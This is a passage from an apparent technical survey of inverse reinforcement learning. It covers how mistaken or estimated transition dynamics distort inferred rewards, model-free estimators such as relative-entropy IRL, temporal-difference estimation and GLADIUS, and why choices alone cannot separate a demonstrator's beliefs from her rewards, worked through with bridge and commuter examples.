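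The example has one decision, a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and one unknown parameter $\theta$, also between 0 and 1. The reward is $a^{\theta}(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, so a high $\theta$ favours high values of $a$. The learner sees the demonstrator choose $a = 1$ and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. However, if this demonstrator's $\theta$ is below 0.001, she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around $a = 1$, which raises the probability density of her choices there by a factor of a billion. Her true $\theta$ is close to 0, so the learner's error is almost as large as the whole range.

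The interval can be so narrow that the quirk hardly affects her overall behaviour. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she chooses a number inside it less than once in a thousand decisions, and the KL divergence between her policy and the model is below 0.01. So the recorded action has the highest density but is still very unusual for her. Hong and colleagues regard the construction as adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

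A demonstrator who plans with slightly wrong transition probabilities gets slightly wrong long-run values, which change the probability of each of her actions by a modest factor. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, she would have to misjudge some transition by more than 5 percentage points before any action's probability could change by a factor of a billion, and even then only in the worst case.

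### When the reward error stays in proportion

The second theorem of Hong and colleagues gives an upper bound. It assumes that a single set of parameters fits the demonstrator's data best, and that her policy and the learner's model are both *strongly log-concave*. This means that, as the reward parameters vary, the logarithm of the probability of any action curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature $c > 0$. Each observed choice then favours one region of parameter values, without a second peak elsewhere. Under these assumptions

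$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

where $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true parameters. $D$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the model at the true reward, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

For a demonstrator whose internal dynamics are wrong, they also bound $D$:

$$D \;\le\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta.$$

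Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The term $\Delta$ is the largest sum of absolute differences between her transition probabilities and those the learner assumes, which is twice the total-variation distance. Together, the two bounds imply that the squared reward error is at most proportional to the error in the dynamics.

The constants in the bound are large, though. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a total-variation distance of 0.01, the bound on $D$ is 16. If $D$ were that large, the demonstrator's choices would typically be millions of times more likely under her own policy than under the learner's model, so the bound rules out very little.

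One can do better when both policies are soft-optimal and every state offers the same number of actions. The two sets of long-run values then differ by at most $\gamma R_{\max}\Delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. The KL divergence between two soft-optimal policies is at most one eighth of the square of the spread in those differences, which gives

$$D \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,\Delta^2}{2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

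In the same example, the bound falls from 16 to about 1.6, or to 0.016 if the dynamics are ten times more accurate. The parameter error, rather than its square, is now at most proportional to the error in the dynamics.

In many problems, the curvature $c$ deserves more attention than the dynamics. It is small when choices hardly depend on the parameter the learner wants to infer. In the bridge example, that parameter is the value the traveller places on a fall, and she thinks a fall has only a 5 percent chance. If she might value a fall anywhere between −10 and +5, $c$ is about 0.0003. When the learner assumes a safe crossing has probability 0.80, the theorem then allows an error of up to 80, while the actual error is 15.

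Strong log-concavity can also fail outright. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid where the value of moving up is the larger of $\theta$ and $10 - \theta$. Moving up is best only when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, so someone who moves up could have a low or high $\theta$, and a small change in the model could switch the learner's estimate from one to the other. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' paper leaves open whether strong log-concavity normally holds, and that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward.

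### What the experiments measured

Hong and colleagues tested their bound on three gridworlds in which the agent moves in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. The agent can settle at a waypoint worth 1, or head for a goal worth an unknown amount greater than 1 and risk getting trapped in lava on the way. The simulated demonstrators underestimate the chance of a slip, so they head for the distant goal even when the waypoint is close and safe. The learner assumes the demonstrators know the real chance. Hong and colleagues calculated exactly how often the demonstrators visit each state, so these results contain no sampling noise.

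The reward error grew as the demonstrators' estimate of the slip probability moved away from 30 percent, but less than proportionally to the divergence between the real and assumed policies. The same error in the slip probability caused a larger reward error in one grid than in the others. The policies also diverged more in that grid, so their divergence predicted the reward error better than the error in the slip probability did.

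Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in Lunar Lander with continuous controls, where the unknown parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The simulated pilots were wrong about how much a unit of engine power would accelerate the craft. They also collected demonstrations from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate the group, then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The reward error fell as the share of the human policy rose, without sudden jumps.

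These results are encouraging, but each task has only one unknown reward parameter, which makes inference easier. The human experiment also improves the learner's model by mixing in the correct one. Researchers who model people don't have that option, and a new model could predict behaviour better while attributing it to the wrong beliefs.

### How both kinds of result can be true

When the learner fits a full table of rewards, it can shape or redistribute them without changing the policy it predicts. The likelihood is flat in those directions, so $c$ is zero and the bound of Hong and colleagues doesn't apply. The counterexamples to robustness use these same directions. The rewards of the two travellers with opposite tastes differ by a redistribution that doesn't change either traveller's plan. When the reward has only one or two well-chosen parameters, most of that freedom disappears, and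 the gridworld results become possible.

The size of the loss accounts for much of the remaining difference. A tiny error in the dynamics can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal options. This reversal can count as a complete failure under the STARC distance, but it barely changes the Euclidean distance. It should matter to someone who wants to know which options a person prefers, but usually not to someone choosing a route for her, because either route would serve her almost equally well.

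### Wrong assumptions about information are rarely small

The bounds above are useful only when the learner's model is nearly right. Steinhardt and Evans consider cases where the model is wrong about what a person can do or what she knows. If the model includes an action that is unavailable to her, the learner may infer that she strongly prefers not to take it. If she knows less than the model assumes, the learner may infer that she doesn't care about something she merely failed to obtain. If she knows more, a sensible plan can look irrational.

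Most of these mistakes are very large errors in the assumed dynamics. The person who walked to the closed café was almost certain that she would get a drink there. A learner that assumes she knew the opening hours assigns that outcome a probability of zero. The total-variation distance between her model and the learner's is then close to 1, its maximum, so a bound that grows with this distance gives no useful guarantee.

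In another example, the error is harder to fix by adjusting transition probabilities. Someone keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them, and the learner infers that she intends to reset them. In the usual models of a person with limited information, she remembers what she has observed, but real people forget some strings of characters and not others.

Long plans make even small errors matter. Suppose a student does 99 days of dull work, certain that it will earn her a qualification, but the learning algorithm assumes she expects a 1 percent chance each day that the plan will fall through. Under that assumption, her chance of success as seen from the first day is $0.99^{99}$, or about 37 percent. To explain why she started, the algorithm must then infer either that the qualification is worth more to her or that she likes dull work.

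A correct account of her goal may eventually predict details, such as which topics she studies and when, better than a wrong one, but Steinhardt and Evans doubt that it always will. They note that simple word-sequence models of language used to predict text better than models based on grammatical trees, even though linguistic theory supported the trees. They suggest giving extra weight to predictions closely tied to the reward, but someone would have to know in advance which predictions those are.

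They also question whether the dynamics will be available at all. A driving simulator can supply the dynamics of parking a car, but for behavior recorded in videos or history books, the transition function is unknown and the states aren't separated from the actions.

### Inexact dynamics when people compare instead of demonstrate

Recent theory has begun to cover learning rewards from preferences instead of demonstrations. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study the case where people compare pairs of recorded trajectories and pick the one they prefer. The learner then doesn't have to reconstruct how a demonstrator planned.

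The dynamics matter because the learner receives only noisy observations of the underlying state. It uses a learned model to estimate the probability of each hidden state at each step, then calculates the trajectory's features from those estimates. The paper calls these probabilities "beliefs", but they are the learner's and are unrelated to $P_B$. The people's comparisons follow the correct features, apart from random choice noise, so this is a case of learner error.

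Their first main theorem bounds the expected error in the hidden-state probabilities after $t$ steps by

$$\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha} \times (\text{error added at each step}), \qquad \alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi).$$

The error added at each step is proportional to the errors in the learned parameters. $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the corresponding overlap between observations. If $\alpha$ is below 1, earlier errors shrink fast enough to keep the total bounded. For $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the total never exceeds twice the error added at each step.

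This condition excludes many familiar tasks. In a large gridworld where each move leads to a neighbouring cell, two distant cells share no possible next state. Then $\kappa_P = 0$ and $\alpha$ is at least 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too conservative when transitions are nearly deterministic.

The bound on the reward error has three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons and shrinks with the square root of that number. The second comes from errors in the hidden-state probabilities, and the third from a term that keeps the estimation problem well behaved. Extra comparisons don't directly reduce either the second or the third. With the paper's choice of settings, both are roughly proportional to the square root of the average error in the hidden-state probabilities, so cutting that error to a quarter roughly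 halves their contribution.

In a synthetic test with 20 states and five reward features, Zolnouri and Cayci varied the number of comparisons from 10 to 50,000 and the average probability error from 0.05 to 0.30. More comparisons reduced the reward error, and larger probability errors generally increased it. They set the probability errors directly instead of learning a model, so the test checks only the last step of the argument.

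As with demonstrations, the constants limit what the theorem can guarantee. One factor in the bound is about 10 in this test, where trajectories have ten steps, but it would be nearly 500 million with 100-step trajectories and the same features. But a person who judges a finished trajectory, unlike a demonstrator, doesn't have to predict what actions will lead to, so her mistaken beliefs about the dynamics need not affect her answer. They can affect it if she judges a partial clip by where she expects it to lead, as in Marklund and Van Roy's example.

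### When an approximate model is good enough

An approximate dynamics model is most likely to be adequate when the reward has few unknown parameters and the demonstrator's choices depend noticeably on each of them. It also helps if the people who use the reward will plan under nearly the same dynamics as the learner assumed, and if the outcomes with uncertain probabilities are similar in value. A rough estimate is risky when it concerns a rare disaster, a permanent outcome or a long chain of steps.

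Whether an error in the inferred reward changes the best action also depends on how far that action leads the next best. Suppose the inferred reward is within $\epsilon$ of the true one for every state and action, after allowing for shaping under the dynamics where it will be used. Long-run values are then off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the best action stays best if its lead is more than $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a lead of more than 0.2 is enough. Viano and colleagues bound the loss in performance from the mismatch in the dynamics, without going through the reward.

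The published constants are usually too loose for a calculation like this, so repeating the inference under several plausible models of the demonstrator's beliefs is often more useful. Suppose we know that the bridge holds 80 percent of the time, but know only that the traveller believes the figure is between 90 and 99 percent. Her choices then imply that a fall is worth between 0 and −90, depending on her exact belief. Across that whole range, the bridge is worth at most 8 to her under the real odds, so the road is at least as good. To choose her route, we only need to know whether she believes the bridge is more than 90 percent safe.

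## When only the learner is ignorant: estimating the dynamics first or doing without a model

Suppose the traveller at the gorge knows that the rope bridge holds 95 percent of the time, but the learner does not. Her believed dynamics equal the real ones ($P_B = P$), so the learner can infer what she expected from whatever it finds out about the bridge. It can fit a transition model to the record of her trips, add records of other people's trips, or test the bridge on site or in a simulator. It can also skip the model and use the recorded outcomes directly to calculate the reward.

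### Counting outcomes, then inferring the reward

The simplest method has two stages. The learner first estimates each transition probability as the share of times that action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$, then runs an ordinary IRL algorithm with these estimates as $P_L$. The first stage can ignore the reward, because what the traveller wants doesn't affect whether the bridge holds. But this method wastes some evidence, since a traveller who knows the bridge reveals something about its safety by choosing to use it. Herman and colleagues' 2016 method uses that evidence by looking for the reward and the transition probabilities that together make the recorded choices and outcomes most likely.

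Suppose the learner has a record of 100 trips. She took the bridge on 73 of them, crossing safely 69 times and falling 4 times. The estimated chance of a safe crossing is 94.5 percent, and since the bridge is worth 9 to her, the inferred worth of a fall is about −8, close to the true −10. But the 95 percent confidence interval for a safe crossing runs from about 87 to 98 percent, and over that range the inferred worth of a fall goes from +2 to −40. Even if the learner knew exactly how often she takes the bridge, it would need about 7,600 crossings to reduce the standard error of the inferred worth of a fall to 1.

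### What a competent demonstrator never shows

More trips by the same person help only with the actions she takes. If there were a third way across the gorge, an old ladder, and she used it on fewer than one trip in a hundred, the learner could work out that the ladder is worth at most about 4.7 to her, against 9 for the bridge, but not why. The ladder may be sound and she may hate climbing, in which case the climb itself takes at least 5.3 off the ladder's value to her. Or she may not mind climbing but know that the ladder always breaks.

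The formula for the reward has the same gap. It subtracts the expected value of the next state from terms that depend on her choices, and the learner has never seen the next state. If that value could be anything between −10 and 10, the reward for climbing could be anything in a range 20 wide.

The gap does little harm as long as nothing at the gorge changes. The traveller knows the ladder, so the learner can rely on her low opinion of it without knowing the reason. But the reason matters if somebody repairs the ladder. If it used to break and she doesn't mind climbing, it's now worth 10 to her and is the best route. If it was always sound, it's still worth no more than 4.7. The demonstrations don't show which case is true, although a reward is supposed to be useful after just this kind of change.

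In theory, a soft-optimal demonstrator eventually tries everything, and several of the proofs below rely on this. In practice, she takes an action whose value is 5 below the best in its state on fewer than one visit in 100, and one that is 10 below on fewer than one in 22,000. States she avoids may never appear in a record of realistic length.

### Other people's trips, tests and simulators

The data used to estimate the dynamics needn't come from an expert. A beginner who climbs the ladder and falls gives the learner as much information about the ladder as an expert would, so the learner can use the beginner's trips to estimate $P$ and only the expert's to infer the reward. This only works if both people face the same dynamics. If the beginner falls because he climbs badly, his trips follow a different transition model from the expert's.

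Imperfect demonstrators can also narrow down the reward directly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work with the *feasible set*, which contains every reward consistent with the behaviour. They assume that each demonstrator falls short of the optimum by no more than a declared amount $\epsilon$. They prove that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if

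$$\epsilon < \frac{\alpha}{|Z|},$$

where $Z$ is the set of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the share of her discounted time that the new one spends outside it. To see why, take a reward spread evenly over $Z$ and zero elsewhere. It makes every earlier demonstrator optimal, but the new one loses $\alpha/|Z|$ under it, which is more than her declared shortfall, so the learner can rule it out.

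The condition is strict. If there are 100 visited pairs and a newcomer spends a fifth of her time on new ones, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.002. For comparison, the average reward in a task with 400 pairs is 0.0025, because Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to add up to 1. Their theorem also assumes the dynamics are known.

If the learner can experiment in the environment, it can collect data on the states and actions that the demonstrations rarely cover. Lindner and colleagues' active exploration method does this, but trying actions that experts avoid takes time and can be risky. A simulator removes the risk, but someone has to write its transition model, and any mistakes in that model carry over into the inferred reward, like any other error in $P_L$.

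### How the set of possible rewards widens

An optimal demonstrator makes the effect of estimated dynamics easy to see. A reward is consistent with her behaviour if there is a value function $V$ for which

$$r(s,a) \le V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

for every action, with equality for the actions she takes. Every one of these constraints contains $P$. If the learner knows only that $P$ lies within a total-variation distance $d$ of its estimate, then for a given $V$ the right-hand side can move by up to $\gamma d\,(\max V - \min V)$ in either direction. The learner has to keep every reward that fits some transition model in that range, so the set widens in proportion to $d$. For an action that nobody has tried, $d$ may be as large as 1.

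Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, turns this into a number of observations. For a fixed $V$ whose values span a range $B$, the learner knows the expected next value to within $\eta$, with probability $1-\delta$, after

$$n = \frac{B^2}{2\eta^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

tries of the action. For the ladder, with a range of 20, about 3,000 climbs are enough to fix the reward for climbing to within 0.5 with 95 percent confidence, given how often she climbs it. In long tasks $B$ can be as large as the range of rewards divided by $1-\gamma$, so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 can multiply the requirement by 100. And the learner needs that many tries for each state–action pair it cares about, with some extra to cover all of them (and all candidate value functions) at once.

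Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list the feasible sets for several kinds of evidence. The sets for demonstrations depend on the transition model, which they note the learner must in practice estimate from a finite sample. The sets for comparisons between two complete trajectories do not depend on that model, because the person judges outcomes that have already happened.

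They propose that the learner should choose whatever does least badly under the worst reward in the feasible set, instead of trusting a single reward from the set. After the ladder was repaired, such a learner would keep to the bridge, because the ladder might still be worth 4.7 or less. It would also report how much it stood to lose, so the user could judge whether a few test climbs were worthwhile.

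### Planning cautiously in a learned world

Offline methods use a fixed data set and can't run further tests. When the states are images or sensor readings, a table of counts is impractical, so the learner trains a neural network to predict the next state. The network makes predictions for every action, including those missing from the data. If it wrongly predicts that the ladder leads safely across, the simulated demonstrator will climb it often. The real demonstrator doesn't, so the algorithm lowers the reward for climbing or, if the reward has few parameters, for reaching the far side.

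Zeng and colleagues, in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023), add a penalty to discourage this. As Kang describes the method, the learner first fits a transition model to the data by maximum likelihood. It then finds the soft-optimal policy in that model for the current reward, with a penalty for relying on actions outside the data. It adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices more likely, and repeats the last two steps. Under restrictive assumptions, including dynamics that are linear in known features, the squared reward error is bounded by a term that shrinks with the square root of the sample size plus a term for the error in the transition model. More demonstrations reduce the first term, but the second shrinks only if the model improves.

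Kang regards the method as a neural version of the economists' two-stage estimator, with one substantive addition, the penalty, which Kang considers useful. However, the penalty makes the method treat the traveller as cautious about the ladder, even though she knows it and only the learner doesn't. If the penalty on an action is 2, the inferred reward for that action has to be 2 higher to explain how often she takes it. A planner that later uses this reward without the penalty will overrate the action by 2.

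### Relative-entropy IRL: reweighting sampled trajectories

Boularias, Kober and Peters introduced an early model-free method in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011). It needs demonstrations, plus trajectories that the learner collects by following a policy of its own in the real environment.

Let $q(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a baseline policy, such as choosing actions at random. The method looks for the distribution over trajectories that is closest to $q$ in KL divergence while its average feature totals match the demonstrator's to within a small tolerance. The solution is

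$$p(\tau) \propto q(\tau)\,\exp\big(\theta \cdot f(\tau)\big),$$

where $f(\tau)$ lists the discounted feature totals of the trajectory and $\theta$ the reward weights. To find $\theta$, the learner repeatedly compares the demonstrator's totals with those that $p$ predicts, and raises the weight of any feature that $p$ underpredicts.

Computing the prediction seems to require the dynamics, because $q(\tau) = D(\tau)\,U(\tau)$. Here $D(\tau)$ is the product of all the transition probabilities along the way (with the probability of the starting state), and $U(\tau)$ is the product of the baseline policy's action probabilities. But the learner's own trajectories turn up with probability $D(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)$, where $\pi(\tau)$ is the same product for the policy it followed. Dividing one by the other cancels $D$. The learner can therefore estimate the prediction as a weighted average over its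 sampled trajectories, with weights

$$w(\tau) = \frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\,\exp\big(\theta \cdot f(\tau)\big).$$

The learner knows every term in this expression. If it samples with the baseline policy, the fraction is 1 and each trajectory counts in proportion to the exponential of its total reward.

Boularias and colleagues compared this model-free method with a maximum-entropy method that first learned a transition model. On a 50-by-50 grid where moves failed 30 percent of the time, the learned model was inaccurate, and the reward inferred from it missed the goal. The model-free method recovered a reward similar to the expert's from 10 demonstrations and 10 random trajectories of 100 steps. The random trajectories could have visited at most a tenth of the grid's 10,000 state–action pairs. On a simulated racetrack the two methods performed about equally well, but there the model-based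 method was given the possible next states and only had to learn how often an action succeeded.

The weights can make the estimate unreliable. A sampled trajectory that scores 10 more than the others counts about 22,000 times as much, so the estimate may depend on only one or two trajectories. Later methods therefore adjust the sampling policy as the reward changes, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning also needs fresh trajectories from the current policy. A learner with only a fixed record cannot use any of these methods.

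The method also has a problem when outcomes depend on luck. It reweights whole trajectories, as the 2008 version of maximum-entropy IRL does, so it treats a fall as something the traveller's policy could have made rarer. She falls on 5 percent of her crossings, the same rate as anyone else, and the method infers that she isn't trying to avoid falls. If the reward is fixed at 10 for a safe crossing and 8 for the road, and the baseline is a random choice between the two routes, the method estimates the reward for a fall at about 9.8, however much data it has. The error comes from the model of her choices, which is wrong for a risky bridge, even though the transition probabilities cancel correctly.

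### The temporal-difference estimator

*Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (Adusumilli and Eckardt, 2019) keeps the soft-optimal model of choice but removes the transition model from the economists' two-stage method. Its estimator needs no new trajectories.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s,a)$. The long-run value of an action then splits into two parts, $Q(s,a) = \theta \cdot h(s,a) + g(s,a)$, where

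$$h(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s',a')\,\big|\,s,a\big]$$

$$g(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(a'|s') + g(s',a')\,\big|\,s,a\big].$$

The first, $h$, is the expected discounted total of each feature if the demonstrator takes $a$ now and then follows her usual policy. The second, $g$, is the extra value she gets from the variety of her later choices. Neither contains $\theta$, so the learner has to compute them only once.

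The learner approximates $h$ by a weighted sum of $k$ chosen functions of the state and action, $h(s,a) \approx \phi(s,a)\cdot\omega$. For one feature, the weights are

$$\hat\omega = \Big[\sum_t \phi_t\,(\phi_t - \gamma\,\phi_{t+1})^{\top}\Big]^{-1} \sum_t \phi_t\, f_t,$$

where $\phi_t$ and $f_t$ are the values at step $t$ of the record, and $\phi_{t+1}$ comes from the state and action that actually followed. This is a single system of $k$ linear equations with no transition probabilities in it. The learner finds $g$ in the same way, after estimating the choice probabilities from the data. It then picks the $\theta$ that makes the recorded choices most likely.

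The commuter from the first section shows what the calculation does. In 200 mornings she takes the bridge 130 times and meets a jam on 13 of them. Let one feature be time spent in the jam. With a separate $\phi$ for each state–action pair, the equations give $h = 0.9 \times 13/130 = 0.09$ for the bridge, and $g$ is zero because she has no choices to make after leaving home. If the learner already knows that setting out over the bridge costs 1 and the ring road costs 2, her choices imply

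$$\log\frac{130}{70} = -1 + 0.09\,\theta_{\text{jam}} + 2,$$

so $\theta_{\text{jam}}$ is about −4.2, near the true −4.

The fraction 13/130 is the estimated transition probability. Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that this holds whenever states are discrete and the functions cover every state–action pair, and that the result is then numerically identical to the two-stage estimate based on counts. In such problems the model-free method has the same sampling error and gaps in coverage as the model-based one.

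The gain comes with continuous states, where a table of counts is impossible. If $h$ is smooth, the error in its estimate is of order $k/\sqrt{n} + k^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the sample size, $k$ is the number of functions combined to approximate $h$, and $\alpha$ is higher for smoother functions. The error from using only $k$ functions is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the error of their best possible combination, a factor of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

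With discrete states, small first-stage errors in the choice probabilities used to compute $g$ have no first-order effect on $\theta$, but errors in the transitions do, even when the learner never estimates the transitions explicitly. With continuous states, this first-order effect slows the convergence of $\theta$. Adusumilli and Eckardt add a correction that cancels it, and they estimate $h$ and $g$ on one half of the data and $\theta$ on the other. The error in $\theta$ then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size again. Their 2019 simulations, on a standard problem about when to replace bus engines, were preliminary.

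The published version of *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Adusumilli and Eckardt, 2025) also offers *approximate value iteration*. This method holds the current estimate fixed, uses it to compute a target for every recorded step, fits a new estimate to the targets by regression, and repeats. Any regression method can be used.

Kang warns that step-by-step versions of the linear method can diverge. In Kang's example, state 1 leads to state 2, which leads to itself, all rewards are zero, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The value estimate is a weight times a single feature, which equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. The right weight is zero, but if 99 percent of the data come from state 1, each update moves the weight further from zero. The example applies when the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated, as in the variant Kang analyses, which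 uses only the transitions after one reference action. The 2019 formula above instead uses the actions the demonstrator took, and Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that its equations have a solution with enough data.

### GLADIUS: fitting values with a correction for chance

GLADIUS, from *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), also works from a fixed record but allows neural networks throughout. Kang, a co-author, describes the algorithm in full in the lecture note.

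The recorded choices determine the differences between $Q$-values within each state, but not the overall level of those values. To fix the level, the method needs an *anchor*, an action in each state whose reward the learner already knows. For the commuter, this could be the ring road, with its reward of −2. The anchor's $Q$-value must equal its known reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, and this one equation per state is enough to fix the levels.

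The learner could therefore train a network for $Q$ with two penalties, one for giving low probability to the recorded choices and one for the squared gap in the anchor equation. The difficulty is that the equation contains an expected value, and the record has only the one next state that happened to follow. If the learner uses this single outcome in place of the expectation, the average squared gap becomes

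$$(\text{true gap})^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s')\,\big|\,s,a\big).$$

If the bridge were the anchor, its outcomes would be 10 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05. Even the correct value, 9, would have an average squared gap of 19. Worse, the network could reduce the penalty by assigning more similar values to a fall and a safe crossing, so minimising it would distort the values.

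GLADIUS removes the extra term with a second network, $\zeta(s,a)$, and alternates between two updates:

1. Move $\zeta(s,a)$ towards $V(s')$ for the recorded next states. Its best fit is the average of $V(s')$, and its remaining squared error is the variance.
2. Adjust $Q$ to make the recorded choices more likely and, on steps where the demonstrator took the anchor action, to reduce the squared gap minus $\gamma^2\,(V(s') - \zeta(s,a))^2$.

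At the end, the inferred reward is $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$. In a deterministic environment the variance is zero, so the learner can leave out the correction.

Kang proves that with unlimited data, any minimiser of the combined objective equals the right $Q$ on the state–action pairs the demonstrator covers. The proof that training finds this $Q$ requires further conditions on the networks. The method also depends on knowing the anchor's reward in every state and on seeing the anchor often enough to learn from it.

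*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) relaxes the anchor requirement. The user fixes the average reward in each state under a reference mix of one or more actions. In medicine, for instance, past outcomes under standard care could supply this average. The learner then estimates the policy with an ordinary classifier and uses the recorded transitions to solve a linear equation for the values. In experiments, this was more stable than an earlier anchor-based method when the anchor was rare or there were many actions. The guarantees still require the data to cover the states that the recorded actions lead to.

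A method that infers rewards without a transition model may still need one later. According to its documentation, econirl's *TD-CCP*, an implementation of the temporal-difference estimator, requires known transitions to compute policies or values, or to predict behaviour under changed conditions.

### Observed outcomes are not expected outcomes

All of these methods use recorded next states, which come from the real dynamics, $P$, but the demonstrator planned with her beliefs, $P_B$. The temporal-difference estimator and GLADIUS average $V(s')$ over the recorded next states, and with enough data this average converges to its expected value under $P$. Up to shaping, the error in the inferred reward is therefore the same as if the learner had a perfectly accurate model of the environment and assumed the demonstrator planned with it. Doing without a model avoids the work of specifying one and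 the errors from specifying it badly, but it doesn't correct for the demonstrator's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics.

Suppose the commuter expects a jam on one morning in ten, but jams actually occur on one in two. She still takes the bridge on 130 mornings out of 200, and now meets a jam on 65 of them. The temporal-difference estimator gives $h = 0.9 \times 65/130 = 0.45$, and her choices imply a $\theta_{\text{jam}}$ of about −0.85, although the true value is still −4. The learner wrongly concludes that she minds sitting in a jam less than setting out over a clear bridge.

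Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show how to compute valid confidence intervals for quantities that depend on an unobserved reward, such as the value of a different policy or of a restricted set of actions. The learner can use flexible machine learning to estimate the demonstrator's policy and the dynamics, and a correction then removes the first-order effect of errors in those estimates. The proofs assume that every action has at least some minimum probability in every state, and that no state or transition is too rare. They also assume that the demonstrator optimises under the same transition probabilities that generate the recorded next states. The intervals therefore account for sampling error but not for errors in the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics.

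When the commuter's beliefs are right and jams are rare, a simple approximate 95 percent interval for $\theta_{\text{jam}}$ from 200 mornings runs from about −8.1 to −0.3, which includes the true value of −4. When she is wrong and jams are common, the interval runs from −1.5 to −0.2, which excludes the true value. The second interval is much narrower because jams are so frequent in the record, and more data would narrow it further around the wrong value.

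A demonstrator's wrong beliefs can mislead the learner even when it only compares two policies under the current dynamics. This comparison doesn't require the exact reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the learner can use the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities instead, provided her beliefs are right. For the traveller who takes the bridge on 73 percent of trips, this puts the bridge ahead of the road by 1. But if she believes that the bridge holds 95 percent of the time and it really holds 80 percent, the road is actually ahead by 2.

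Nor will a poor fit give the problem away, since a reward inferred under the wrong dynamics can still reproduce her choices exactly.

A method with an explicit transition model has one practical advantage here, because the analyst can replace $P_L$ with a guess at the demonstrator's beliefs and run the inference again. With a model-free method, the analyst has to reweight the data instead, giving each recorded transition the weight $P_B(s'|s,a)/P(s'|s,a)$. In the commuter's case, the 65 mornings with a jam count 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 each and the 65 clear ones count 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each. The weighted data have 13 jams in 130 crossings, which restores the estimate of −4.2. But the analyst already has to know what the demonstrator believed to compute those weights.

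## Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from rewards, and what evidence can

The demonstrator plans using her beliefs, but her choices in a single task are compatible with any beliefs, however many choices the learner records. Data *identify* a quantity if an unlimited amount of data, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. Without further assumptions, choices identify neither beliefs nor rewards.

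### Any beliefs can explain any behaviour

Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, any candidate beliefs $P'$ and any function $h$ of the state. Now define the reward

$$r'(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + h(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P'(s'|s,a)\,h(s').$$

Someone who has this reward and plans on $P'$ will follow $\pi$ exactly. To check this, guess that her value function is $h$. The long-run value of an action is then

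$$Q(s,a) = r'(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P'(s'|s,a)\,h(s') = \log \pi(a|s) + h(s),$$

and the value of a state is

$$\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a) = h(s) + \log \sum_a \pi(a|s) = h(s),$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. The guess therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equations, which have only one solution. Her policy is $\exp(Q(s,a) - h(s)) = \pi(a|s)$.

This is the theorem of Cao and colleagues with a shorter proof. The proof does not require $P'$ to be correct, so every set of beliefs is consistent with the record under some reward.

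Setting $h = 0$ gives the reward $\log \pi(a|s)$, which fits the demonstrator's choices whatever the demonstrator believes about the dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of the candidate policies, the maximum causal entropy IRL problem is equivalent to behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood. A learner that puts no restriction on the reward therefore only copies the demonstrator's behaviour.

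Choices do rule out some rewards. Suppose the reward is zero everywhere and every state offers the same number of actions. All states are then equally valuable, so the demonstrator should pick each action equally often, whatever she believes about the dynamics. If she favours one action, her reward cannot be zero everywhere.

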